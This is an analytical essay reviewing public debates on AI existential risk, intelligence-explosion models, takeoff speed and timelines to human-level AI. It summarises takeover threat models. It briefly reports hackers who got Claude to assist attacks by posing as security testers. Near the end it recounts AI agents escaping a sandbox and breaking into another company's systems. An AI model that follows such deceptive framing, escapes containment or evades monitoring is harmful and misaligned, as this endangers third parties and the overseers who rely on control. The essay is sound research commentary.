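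These events test whether defenders can keep up with human attackers who have similarly capable AI. They provide little evidence about a system far more capable than any protector, which might find kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. A company can also learn from a breach, restore its files and repair the flaw, but an existential catastrophe, by definition, leaves no chance to recover.

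The attacks with Claude are also relevant to Bengio's reading of the NRA remark. According to Anthropic, the hackers got the model to help partly by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defenses. A protective AI would have to be good at breaking into other machines, and anyone who could deceive it about whom it was protecting could use that skill to attack others.

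## Whether the step to superhuman AI would be sudden

A machine that improved itself at runaway speed might become too capable for protective AI to be much use against it. The debaters said surprisingly little about whether this could happen.

Nobody raised self-improvement in the 2019 Facebook thread. After the Munk Debate, a commenter under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* listed the incoherence of foom, or rapid self-improvement, among the skeptics' best points. Karl von Wendt, who wrote the post, replied, "Nobody argued pro foom." He was defending his own side, but Video Highlight's summary of the film largely supports him. Tegmark mentioned recursive self-improvement only in a list of what machines could do once they were superhuman, which is not an argument that they would become superhuman quickly. LeCun replied that people build these systems step by step.

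Before 2025, the debates between Hotz and Yudkowsky and between Hanson and Shapira dealt with takeoff most directly. Tegmark later returned to the subject in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate with a former White House adviser. The listing shows a segment of nearly eleven minutes on the risks of recursive self-improvement.

### The argument and a simple model

The argument for an intelligence explosion has four premises. The first is that AI can do AI research, and the second is that better AI does it better. The third is that the returns on that research do not fall too fast, although each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The fourth is that no shortage of other inputs, such as chips or time for experiments, holds the research back.

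Good's 1965 argument rests on the first two. Economists have studied falling returns in other fields, such as chip-making. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress continued because companies hired those researchers, whereas in an intelligence explosion AI would do the added research.

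A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. Let A be the ability of AI systems and t the time:

dA/dt = cA^k

In this model, the speed at which ability grows equals c times present ability raised to the power k. The constant c sets the general pace, and k sets how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. After ability doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much growth, but progress is 2^k times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the last. If k is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.

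| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. If k is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so AI still reaches that level, but slowly. If k is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The second ten then take only about 17 months, and the infinitely many that follow take about 6 months in total, so the whole series ends roughly 93 months after it began. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must interrupt this growth before then.

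The difference between a world with k at 1.2 and one with k at 1 is hard to see early on. After two doublings, the first is less than two months ahead. An intelligence explosion can therefore look like steady progress for years, at least to anyone who expects a sudden start.

The fourth premise can fail even if AI becomes a brilliant researcher. Suppose 80% of the time on a project goes to thinking and programming, and 20% to waiting for experiments to run. An AI that does the thinking and programming ten times as fast finishes the project 3.6 times as fast. An AI that does them instantly finishes only five times as fast, because the experiments still have to run. If nothing speeds up the experiments, further gains in ability eventually stop speeding up progress. In the equation, k falls to zero and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

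### What the debaters claimed about speed

LeCun mainly argued that superhuman AI is "not going to be an event". In his interview with Griffiths, which The Hub transcribed, he said that machines that far surpass human intelligence the instant people turn them on exist only in science fiction. He expected engineers to make systems smarter step by step in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), where they could switch the systems off.

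This is probably right about the beginning, since even the fastest row of the table starts with a doubling that lasts a year, but it doesn't show whether later doublings would get shorter. LeCun doubted that machines would improve themselves because engineers struggled to keep the best AI system running for even an hour without crashing. He sensibly limited the point to "not anytime soon", since AI agents now work for far longer than that.

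Griffiths also asked whether progress would shoot upward like a hockey stick. LeCun said growth would stay exponential until it reached physical limits, for example in making chips, and would then level off into an S-curve. He said every real-world process eventually does this. He did not know when growth would level off, but added that it seemed to be lasting longer than people had first expected.

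LeCun was right that growth must level off, but the height at which it does so matters more. One can add a ceiling to the model by multiplying the right side by (1 − A/M), where A is the AI's ability and M is the greatest ability any system can reach. If M is twice the human level, AI that has caught up with people improves at half the speed it would have without a ceiling. If M is a thousand times the human level, it improves only 0.1 percent more slowly, though the growth curve is S-shaped in both cases. LeCun expected machines to surpass people, so he could not have put the ceiling at the human level.

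Pinker made a more basic objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He denied that intelligence is a single scale along which a mind can rise without limit, gaining the power to solve any problem. If he is right, there is no obvious quantity for A to represent. But the explosion argument can rely on a narrower ability, such as skill at AI research, which one might measure by how quickly a laboratory finds ways to train an equally good model with half the computing power. A machine could excel at AI research and still be very bad at predicting an election. Pinker's point is a stronger objection to the next step, from rapid progress in AI research to superiority at everything else. His remark to Russell that learning about the physical world takes slow experiments is also an objection to that step.

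Mitchell doubted that AI could take over AI research. She told Griffiths that humans are "such a big part of what AI is", and she did not expect this to change soon.

Tegmark thought the change had begun. In his interview with Griffiths, he said that thinkers had warned for years against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to program, and that companies had done both. He said GPT-4 could program so well that self-improving AI "feels a lot less abstract now". He also spoke of AI doing a year's research in nine hours, an almost thousandfold speedup. That would be a very large c, but it would not establish an explosion, because it would not show whether each advance makes the next one easier. The speedup also applies only to research that doesn't have to wait for an experiment.

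Bengio said that once researchers work out the principles behind human cognition, digital machines will have an extra advantage, because many computers can share what they learn "in a way we can't". He was responding to Griffiths, who had suggested that once one machine learns something, all the others know it immediately, and had asked whether the technology might already be improving itself. Bengio did not claim that it was, and he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. Shared learning is a good reason to expect machines to pass people soon after they catch up. But machines gain this advantage only once, as with Tegmark's speedup, and it need not grow with each round of improvement.

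### Hotz and Yudkowsky

Hotz began the August 2023 debate by accepting that AI could improve itself and that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He did not accept that intelligence could go critical on a server farm, like a nuclear chain reaction, and then kill everybody with diamond nanobots. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

Hotz doubted that AI would improve itself in a rapid chain reaction. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster does not require such speed, only a large enough gap between AI and people, and he asked Hotz how big a gap in ability and speed would be fatal. This was a reasonable defense of his conclusion, but it did not address Hotz's doubt about the chain reaction.

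Hotz repeatedly argued that timing mattered. He said that people need to know how fast AI is advancing to know when to shut it down, and that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before they acted. Most importantly, he said, time would let researchers solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at this and said that things would not go that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on the problem and they were not going to solve it. So speed did matter to his case after all, at least here, because his low opinion of the present researchers would matter little if takeoff lasted a century.

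Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed that growth would probably not be strictly hyperbolic, as it would be if k were above 1, though Yudkowsky thought it might come close in practice. When Hotz asked about AIs that rewrite their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer talked about this because people found it hard to believe and he didn't need it. Hotz repeatedly took such remarks as agreement that there would be no foom, and Yudkowsky kept correcting him. Yudkowsky has written elsewhere that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be enough to set off a foom, and that he is less sure about anything weaker.

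Hotz and Yudkowsky came closest to arguing about limits when they discussed what a superintelligence could work out without experiments. Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had learned from data on known proteins rather than deriving the shapes from quantum theory. Yudkowsky answered that it had needed no new experiments. Both were correct. The data came from decades of laboratory work, so AlphaFold shows how much a machine can learn from old experiments, but not that it could have predicted the shapes without them.

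Hotz and Yudkowsky made no progress on nanobots. Hotz said that designing them is a hard search problem, and when Yudkowsky asked why, Hotz said that Yudkowsky couldn't do it.

Hotz, writing as geohot, made a better argument the next day. He said that since everyone accepts that a superintelligence could not crack AES, a standard form of encryption, they should also accept that many other searches will remain hard for it. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as magic. But AES, unlike chemistry or AI research, was designed to leave an attacker no useful clues.

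Hotz also argued from energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Hotz thought the brain was already close to this limit and that silicon chips, which he put at 10 to 10,000 times above it, would soon get close to it too. During the debate, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain was about a million times above the limit. Even if Hotz was right, the limit applies to efficiency, not total ability. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains.

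His blog post also explains why he expected the rise of AI to be "slow and predictable". He estimated that all the world's computers together perform 2 zettaflops (2 × 10^21 calculations a second), and all human brains 160,000 zettaflops. Computers would therefore need about 16 more doublings to catch up, which would take about 65 years at his assumed rate of one doubling every four years.

Hotz's calculation keeps the doubling time fixed, which assumes that k is 1, although he and Yudkowsky disagreed about the value of k. If the first doubling takes four years, the machines catch up in about 28 years with a k of 1.2 but need about 230 with a k of 0.8. A four-year doubling time also looks too long for AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate 16 doublings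 take less than 14 years. But most of that growth came from companies buying more chips, so it is not evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

Hotz expected machines to make the economy double every two years instead of every 23, and thought this sounded "awesome". Only something like a doubling every day would scare him.

Listeners noticed that little of the debate between George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky concerned how fast AI would improve. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* says that the two men "glossed over" foom and that Yudkowsky was wrong to think they had no disagreement about it. They spent much of their time on what superhuman machines would do, although both accepted that people cannot predict this in detail. Miessler summarized Hotz's main argument as the claim that people have time, and disagreed. Yet his only reason for thinking Yudkowsky might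 be wrong was the similar idea that AI might not go from invisible to unstoppable all at once.

### Hanson and Shapira

In July 2024 Shapira took up the argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun in 2008. Hanson is skeptical of foom, but according to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he thinks the next big change will probably cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to two months. At that rate, the economy would grow 64-fold each year. He and Shapira disagreed about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected the whole world to speed up together, rather than one AI in one laboratory.

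Hanson drew his evidence from history, which he sees as a small number of eras, including foraging, farming and industry, with roughly exponential growth in each and a large jump in the growth rate between them. In the model, k stays near 1 while c occasionally jumps. Shapira objected that human brains had stayed about the same throughout, whereas AI would change the thing that does the improving. Hanson replied that every transition had removed some limiting factor, so a change of this kind would not be new.

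Hanson also said that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the rest, because they grow by trading with it. Shapira pointed out after the debate that apes and horses had not grown along with the human economy. Horses were no longer part of it once people stopped needing them for transport. This is a good objection because it shows that parts of an economy grow together only while they remain useful to one another.

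Shapira thought of another argument after the debate, this one based on Hanson's own theory. Hanson had said that innovation consists of invention and diffusion, and that diffusion usually matters more. Shapira noted that an idea would spread from one part of a giant AI to another in under a millisecond. If slow diffusion has been the main limit on growth, removing that limit should make growth much faster. This argument works for ideas that stay inside computers, but a better battery would still have to be manufactured, approved by regulators and adopted by customers. Hanson might well have made this objection if Shapira had raised the argument during the debate.

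Hanson and Shapira came closest to discussing an intelligence explosion when Shapira argued that the ability to reach goals is a single dimension, and that engineers might raise it very quickly, perhaps within a year, just as they had far outdone animals at transportation. Hanson asked whether this ability would feed back on itself, since better transportation doesn't make it much easier to improve transportation. This was the right question because it concerns k. Shapira answered, "Let's not even talk about self-improvement," and turned instead to evolution, which kept enlarging the human brain until childbirth became dangerous. He took this to mean that somewhat bigger or better brains would have been much more capable still.

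Hanson thought that culture, the ability to copy useful behavior from others, mattered more than brain size, since people had large brains for half a million years. He readily agreed that the ceiling is far above present human capacities, but a high ceiling doesn't show that AI would approach it quickly. Later in the debate, Hanson said he still hadn't seen Shapira connect his worries to foom.

Hanson gets his low probability of doom by multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions he thinks doom requires. A weak system has to improve by many orders of magnitude, and across many fields, while people fail to monitor and stop it. It also has to have goals and act on them, stop serving its makers, hold values that differ from theirs, and meet no effective resistance from other AIs. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are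 true is 0.8%.

Shapira objected that one can make any position look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Hanson reasonably asked what underlying event would make all the steps happen together. Shapira's best answer, in his later commentary, was that if a system has improved enormously in a short time and has the wrong goals, people have probably failed to monitor it properly. If the rapid improvement has a 50% chance and makes each of the other six assumptions 80% likely, the total is 13%, not 0.8%. This argument depends heavily on a sudden takeoff, because that makes the other failures easier to believe.

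### Whether the danger depends on speed

Shapira nevertheless wrote that his case does not depend on foom happening at any particular rate. Even years or decades would be "fast enough", he thought, unless people could align the AI and raise their own intelligence to match. Yudkowsky did not mention speed in his closing argument against Hotz. According to a transcription in *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, he compared the hope of surviving among misaligned superintelligences to designing a perpetual motion machine. No arrangement of gears produces energy from nothing, and he argued that, in the same way, no scheme for playing powerful AIs off against one another will lead to people living happily if none of the AIs wants that.

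Some AI risk proponents reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated the question with Yudkowsky in writing in 2021. He had proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense and still considered the risk serious. Economic growth during such a takeoff would be faster than any in history, so the term can mislead people who take it to mean a century of gradual change.

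Tegmark's argument that people will hand control to machines in order to stay competitive needs no explosion at all.

A gradual takeoff does change what proponents have to show. If AI takes ten years to go from harmless to unstoppable, rather than a weekend, they have to explain why people fail to act in that time. Competition is one explanation, and Bengio offered climate change as an example of a danger people have long known about but not done enough to address. These explanations are plausible, but they concern politics and business, so a skeptic can accept everything proponents believe about intelligence and still expect governments to do better.

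A slow takeoff would also provide the intermediate systems that LeCun's plan requires, since he proposes making each system safe before building a smarter one. The post on the Hotz debate asked why people could not fight a dangerous AI with the weaker ones they had already built. In a slow takeoff, those weaker AIs would at least not be much less capable than the dangerous one.

Hanson said the change would take something like five years rather than happen "on one weekend", and that people who tracked the right statistics would see it coming. The statistic he preferred was the share of jobs that AI takes over. He thought people could do little about AI's dangers in advance, and he relied on this extra time in arguing that they should wait until they had concrete systems to test.

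Shapira doubted that people could react in time. During the debate he said that humans had escaped the ecosystem that keeps other species in check, and suggested that AI might leave the human economy in a similar way. Hanson answered that other species had no councils, no police and very little ability to coordinate. In his later commentary Shapira added the example of the Tasmanian tiger, which humans drove to extinction by 1936. A tiger that noticed the Industrial Revolution could have done nothing, because its species needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. Hanson's answer also works against this example, since people can respond by passing laws instead of evolving, although laws take time too.

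The model gives a rough estimate of how early people would have to start acting. With k at 1.2, the time left before the series ends is about 7.7 times as long as the next doubling. A government that needs three years to agree on and enforce a law would have to begin while doublings still take at least 4.7 months. With k at 1.5, the time left is only 3.4 times the next doubling, so the government would have to begin while doublings still take more than ten months. Waiting for clear proof of acceleration uses up some of the time left to act.

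Even steady exponential growth leaves less time than people tend to expect. When Hotz said the danger was a problem for later generations, Yudkowsky answered that exponentials do not work that way. Something that doubles every year grows from 1% of its limit to 100% in less than seven years.

### Evidence from AI research since the debates

In 2023 both sides were guessing about how much AI would contribute to AI research. Early measurements favored the skeptics. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when METR allowed them to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This suggests that researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them may be unreliable.

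In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

This largely confirms the first premise and goes against Mitchell's expectation that people would remain central for the foreseeable future. It is also some evidence for the second premise, but a single doubling of the pace does not show that k is above 1. In the model, when k is 1.2, the pace of progress doubles with every five doublings of ability. A useful new tool could also double the pace, but only once. Distinguishing these two cases requires several measurements over time. Machines can also check their own work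 most easily on well-specified tasks, and it is harder to measure how well they choose which experiments are worth running.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the acceleration to continue. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The group therefore takes seriously the possibility that the whole step will take less than a year, which would be far more sudden than anything LeCun or Hotz described. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

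Skeptics now focus on what else the research needs, above all computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made points that support each side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026. He wrote that the recent growth in what models can do has come more from better algorithms than from larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This weakens the argument that AI can improve only as fast as companies build data centers, because better software can improve AI using existing chips. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips.

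In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI developers to estimate how far research labor can make up for scarce computing power. In one version of their analysis, labor could largely replace computing power, so adding many AI researchers would greatly speed up progress. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier, the two were complements, so adding researchers without adding chips would soon achieve little. They could not tell from the data which version was right. The same year, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, judged that feedback from AI research could plausibly be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, but they too were very uncertain.

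In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main limit on the speed of change lies outside the laboratory. Organizations take years to adopt new methods, they wrote, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and AI often has to learn from real use. A hospital, for example, will not let a system treat patients merely because it does well on a test. Their argument resembles Hanson's about diffusion, and it is stronger for medicine or transport than for AI research, where the company that invents a tool can start using it immediately. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories could therefore advance far before it appeared in the job statistics that Hanson planned to watch.

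METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the acceleration it reported. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In November Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it had based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Hanson was right that someone would be able to watch the acceleration as it happened, but so far Anthropic's own employees have the best view of it.

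## How near human-level AI was thought to be

The debaters had more to say about when AI would match people than about how fast it would improve afterwards. In 2019, nobody in the Facebook thread gave a date. LeCun wrote that until researchers could see a path to designing autonomous AI, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial example of a pointless dispute. Bengio told another commenter that such machines were "not for tomorrow". But *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* also quotes him as writing that it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

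Three years later, LeCun published a design himself. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his position paper, has a title that repeats almost word for word what he had said was missing. By his own test, the debaters had a design to argue about by the time they met in Toronto, although nobody had built it.

### Forecasts made in 2023

In his interview before the Munk Debate, Bengio said he did not know when superhuman AI would arrive, and that people should start work on the danger "whether it's three years or 30 years". Von Wendt's table of the debaters' positions gives Bengio's range as 5 to 20 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed Bengio's mind, and he was struck that their abilities came from more computing power and data, not from new science. He thought they still lacked System 2, a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought, and that researchers might find the missing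 ingredients in a few years or in decades.

Tegmark cited the shortest forecast, but it was not his own. He told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years "or maybe even next year", and concluded there was no time to let companies regulate themselves. When Griffiths brought up LeCun's comparison of current AI to a rat's brain, Tegmark replied that rats cannot translate English into Chinese. He added that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language.

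LeCun's timeline for human-level AI was closer to Bengio's than their opposing sides in the debate suggest. Steven Byrnes understood LeCun to mean that it might also arrive in 5 to 20 years, though not from language models. Mitchell saw no prospect of it in the foreseeable future and never said how many years that covered. According to The Hub's transcript, she told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years.

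| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | Bengio | Machines that surpass people are "not for tomorrow" | No date to test |
| June 2023 | Bengio | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years | The range begins in mid-2028 |
| June 2023 | Tegmark, citing others | Superhuman AI in one or two years | Did not happen |
| June 2023 | Mitchell | No superhuman AI in the foreseeable future | No date to test |
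| June 2023 | LeCun | Language models that predict one word at a time gone within five years | Runs to mid-2028 |
| January 2025 | LeCun | A new kind of AI architecture within three to five years | Runs to 2028–2030 |
| Spring 2026 | LeCun | At best a good path to human-level AI within five years | Runs to 2031 |

Bengio's other figure, 10 to 50%, was for the chance that superhuman AI would arrive, though von Wendt at first took it for the chance of catastrophe. Bengio explained in a comment under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that it came from a show of hands at a workshop. The researchers there worked on reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, and most knew little or nothing about AI safety, so they were not committed pessimists. But a show of hands at one workshop is a rough measure of opinion, and Bengio did not say in the comment by what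 date they expected superhuman AI. Any probability of catastrophe from superhuman AI would have to be lower, since something must also go wrong after it arrives.

### LeCun's case against language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call such a model autoregressive. LeCun argued that errors accumulate along the way. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is

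P(n) = (1 − e)^n.

*Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on a 2023 keynote by LeCun, records this formula and his conclusion that nobody can fix these models to make them factual.

| Chance of error at each token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a single wrong token ruins the answer and that the model never corrects its mistakes. People couldn't write long proofs under those conditions either, and they manage by rereading and correcting their work. A model that catches nine errors out of ten moves down one row in the table. When a program can test the finished answer, the model can also try again. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right, ten independent attempts include at least one right answer 99% of the time.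 Computer code and formal proofs can be tested this way, which is probably one reason language models became so good at them.

LeCun seems to have known of possible solutions to the problem. Another listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), list among them a planner on top of the model, or a "chain of thought". OpenAI did something like a chain of thought in September 2024 with o1, which still chose one token at a time but had been trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

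Later measurements found that AI agents' success fell with task length much as LeCun's formula predicted. METR reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks agents complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. An agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks would then finish a quarter of two-hour tasks and only 6% of four-hour ones. But at the rate of improvement METR measured, the one-hour limit would grow to more than three hours within a year, so the problem does not look unfixable.

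His second complaint was that these models cannot plan, because they commit to each word before working out where the sentence is going. But producing words in order does not rule out planning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of its models while it wrote rhyming couplets, and found that it often chose a rhyme before starting the second line. In one case the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

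LeCun's strongest argument concerns the physical world. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he listed four abilities that intelligent behavior requires: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He then compared the data used to train a language model with the data a child receives through sight. A large language model of the time learned from about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 20 megabytes a second the optic nerve has delivered about 10^15 bytes, fifty times the model's training data. LeCun concluded that most of what people know cannot have come from language.

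The comparison shows how much information is available to a child, but not how much the child needs. One second of video is nearly the same as the next, and children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun had also been wrong before about what text leaves out. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023 ordinary chatbots could answer questions about such situations.

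Knowing that the object will move is still much easier than predicting what a camera will see. Suppose a car approaches a fork in the road, where half of all cars go left and half go right. A language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. But suppose a machine must predict the car's position as a single number, with left as −1 and right as +1, and is trained with a penalty equal to the square of its error. Guessing either side gives an average penalty of 2 (0 half the time and 4 the other half), while guessing 0 always gives a penalty of 1. The machine therefore learns to predict 0, which would put the car in the barrier between the two roads. In video, the same effect produces a blur.

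LeCun wanted to avoid this by having machines predict an abstract description of the next scene instead of every pixel. According to The Decoder, his later criticism centered on the contrast between separate tokens and continuous reality. This argument is stronger than the one about accumulating errors, but it doesn't apply to every image generator. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora learn to produce one possible future instead of the average, although early versions often got simple physics wrong.

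### Mitchell's case

Mitchell started from childhood too, but she emphasized action more. She told Griffiths that people have bodies and act on the world from infancy to see how it works, and that they learn basic things about objects and other people that nobody writes down on Wikipedia. Language models "only are passively trained on language", so she did not think they could have this kind of knowledge.

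Researchers had already found that a model can learn about things its training data doesn't show directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of which pieces stood where, and when the researchers altered that record, the model's predictions changed to match. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only which moves tend to follow which.

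But these internal models of the world can be inaccurate. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in New York and reported in 2024 that it could give nearly perfect directions. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, the map included streets that do not exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the model's accuracy from almost 100% to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the city would have found a detour. This supports Mitchell's suspicion that a model can give good answers despite a poor understanding, which matters most when something unexpected happens.

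In December 2024, Mitchell asked in her newsletter, *AI*, whether OpenAI's o3 had solved abstract reasoning, after it did very well on puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few colored grids. In 2025 she and colleagues gave reasoning models simpler puzzles of this type and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them got about as many answers right as people did, but their rules relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people's did.

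### The five-year bet

LeCun told Griffiths in June 2023, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear". He said they would be replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan. He had made much the same prediction about ChatGPT at Northeastern University in May. He apparently repeated it in the Munk Debate itself, because a commenter who preferred the skeptics' arguments praised his "audacious concrete prediction" about language models, while reserving judgment on whether it would come true.

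LeCun made it again at the World Science Festival, in a discussion listed in World Science Festival's *AI* (2023) as an online event on 24 November. The physicist Brian Greene moderated. The other participants, according to the festival's program, were Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. A viewer posted a detailed summary under the festival's recording, and it matches the recording's chapter list in outline. According to the summary, LeCun proposed that researchers first build machines with the common sense of a cat, and predicted that objective-driven AI with world models would replace autoregressive language models within five years.

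Bubeck was much more impressed with GPT-4. He had led an evaluation of the model before its release, and Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) describes his team's finding that the model showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. At the festival, according to the viewer's summary, he said that it could reason effectively but could not truly plan. LeCun would have agreed about planning. The summary then records the question of whether planning requires a new architecture or would emerge if companies made the existing one larger. Harris was less concerned with architecture than with the companies' incentives to release powerful systems quickly.

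Companies have made models larger, but they have also trained them to reason and given them tools, and the resulting systems can carry out long tasks. As of December 2026, the leading models still generate tokens one after another, so LeCun is losing the bet as he worded it, with about a year and a half to go. He can say that the plain next-word predictors of 2023 have given way to systems that reason and plan better. But he had expected this improvement to come from a different kind of machine, and the leading companies achieved it by extending the kind he wanted to abandon.

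His later forecasts are more cautious. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, at Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge "within the next three to five years", though it could emerge without replacing existing designs. Brown University (2026) reports that in spring 2026 he hoped at best to be on a good path to human-level AI in another five years, and that he called the industry's expectation that language models will get there "complete BS". By then investors had put more than $1 billion into his company, so he has a stake in this question too.

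### What the models can do in 2026

In her 2023 interview, Mitchell complained about a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out machines. She had looked into it and found that a human tester had suggested hiring somebody and had typed everything in, and that the model had no access to the web. Her correction was fair at the time, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone guiding them through it.

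LeCun is not worried by this either. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. His own plan in 2023 had also relied on sandboxes. He may well be right about what caused the accident, but an agent that gets out of a sandbox and into another company's systems has carried out a long series of dependent steps, which should be difficult for a machine that can't plan.

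Mathematics is the clearest case of a machine outperforming people. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Only three years earlier, the company was saying its models were good at grade-school mathematics. In 2023, Mitchell's side had expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. It did not do so in mathematics, but one field is far from the "nearly all intellectual tasks" that superintelligence requires.

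In October 2026 LeCun said in Seoul that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet there is still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can, and no robot that can do a new job without training. These remarks come from IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. On 30 November IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) quoted him as saying that training on written data alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

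That claim is narrower than his bet, and it may be true without counting against the systems that companies now build. Leading models learn from images as well as text, and from feedback on whether they succeed at tasks. Language models can also help control robots. In July 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 turned a model trained on web text and pictures into one that output a robot arm's movements as tokens, and the arm could follow some instructions that were not in its robot training. LeCun's example of the teenager remains a good one, since no machine learns to drive that quickly. But it shows that people learn more efficiently, not that machines cannot learn the same thing with more data.

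He has also come to give prediction more credit for what it achieved. In 2023 he told Griffiths that recent progress was conceptually "not particularly surprising" to researchers. In a conversation published as Manyika and LeCun (2026), he said he was surprised that such a simple method had worked so well for text.

Mitchell has changed her position somewhat more. In 2023 she doubted that language models could have the kind of world model people use to deal with novelty. In March 2026 she said she did not think they had one "yet". She also told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought a body makes learning more efficient. She remains critical of people who describe AI systems as sentient or scheming.

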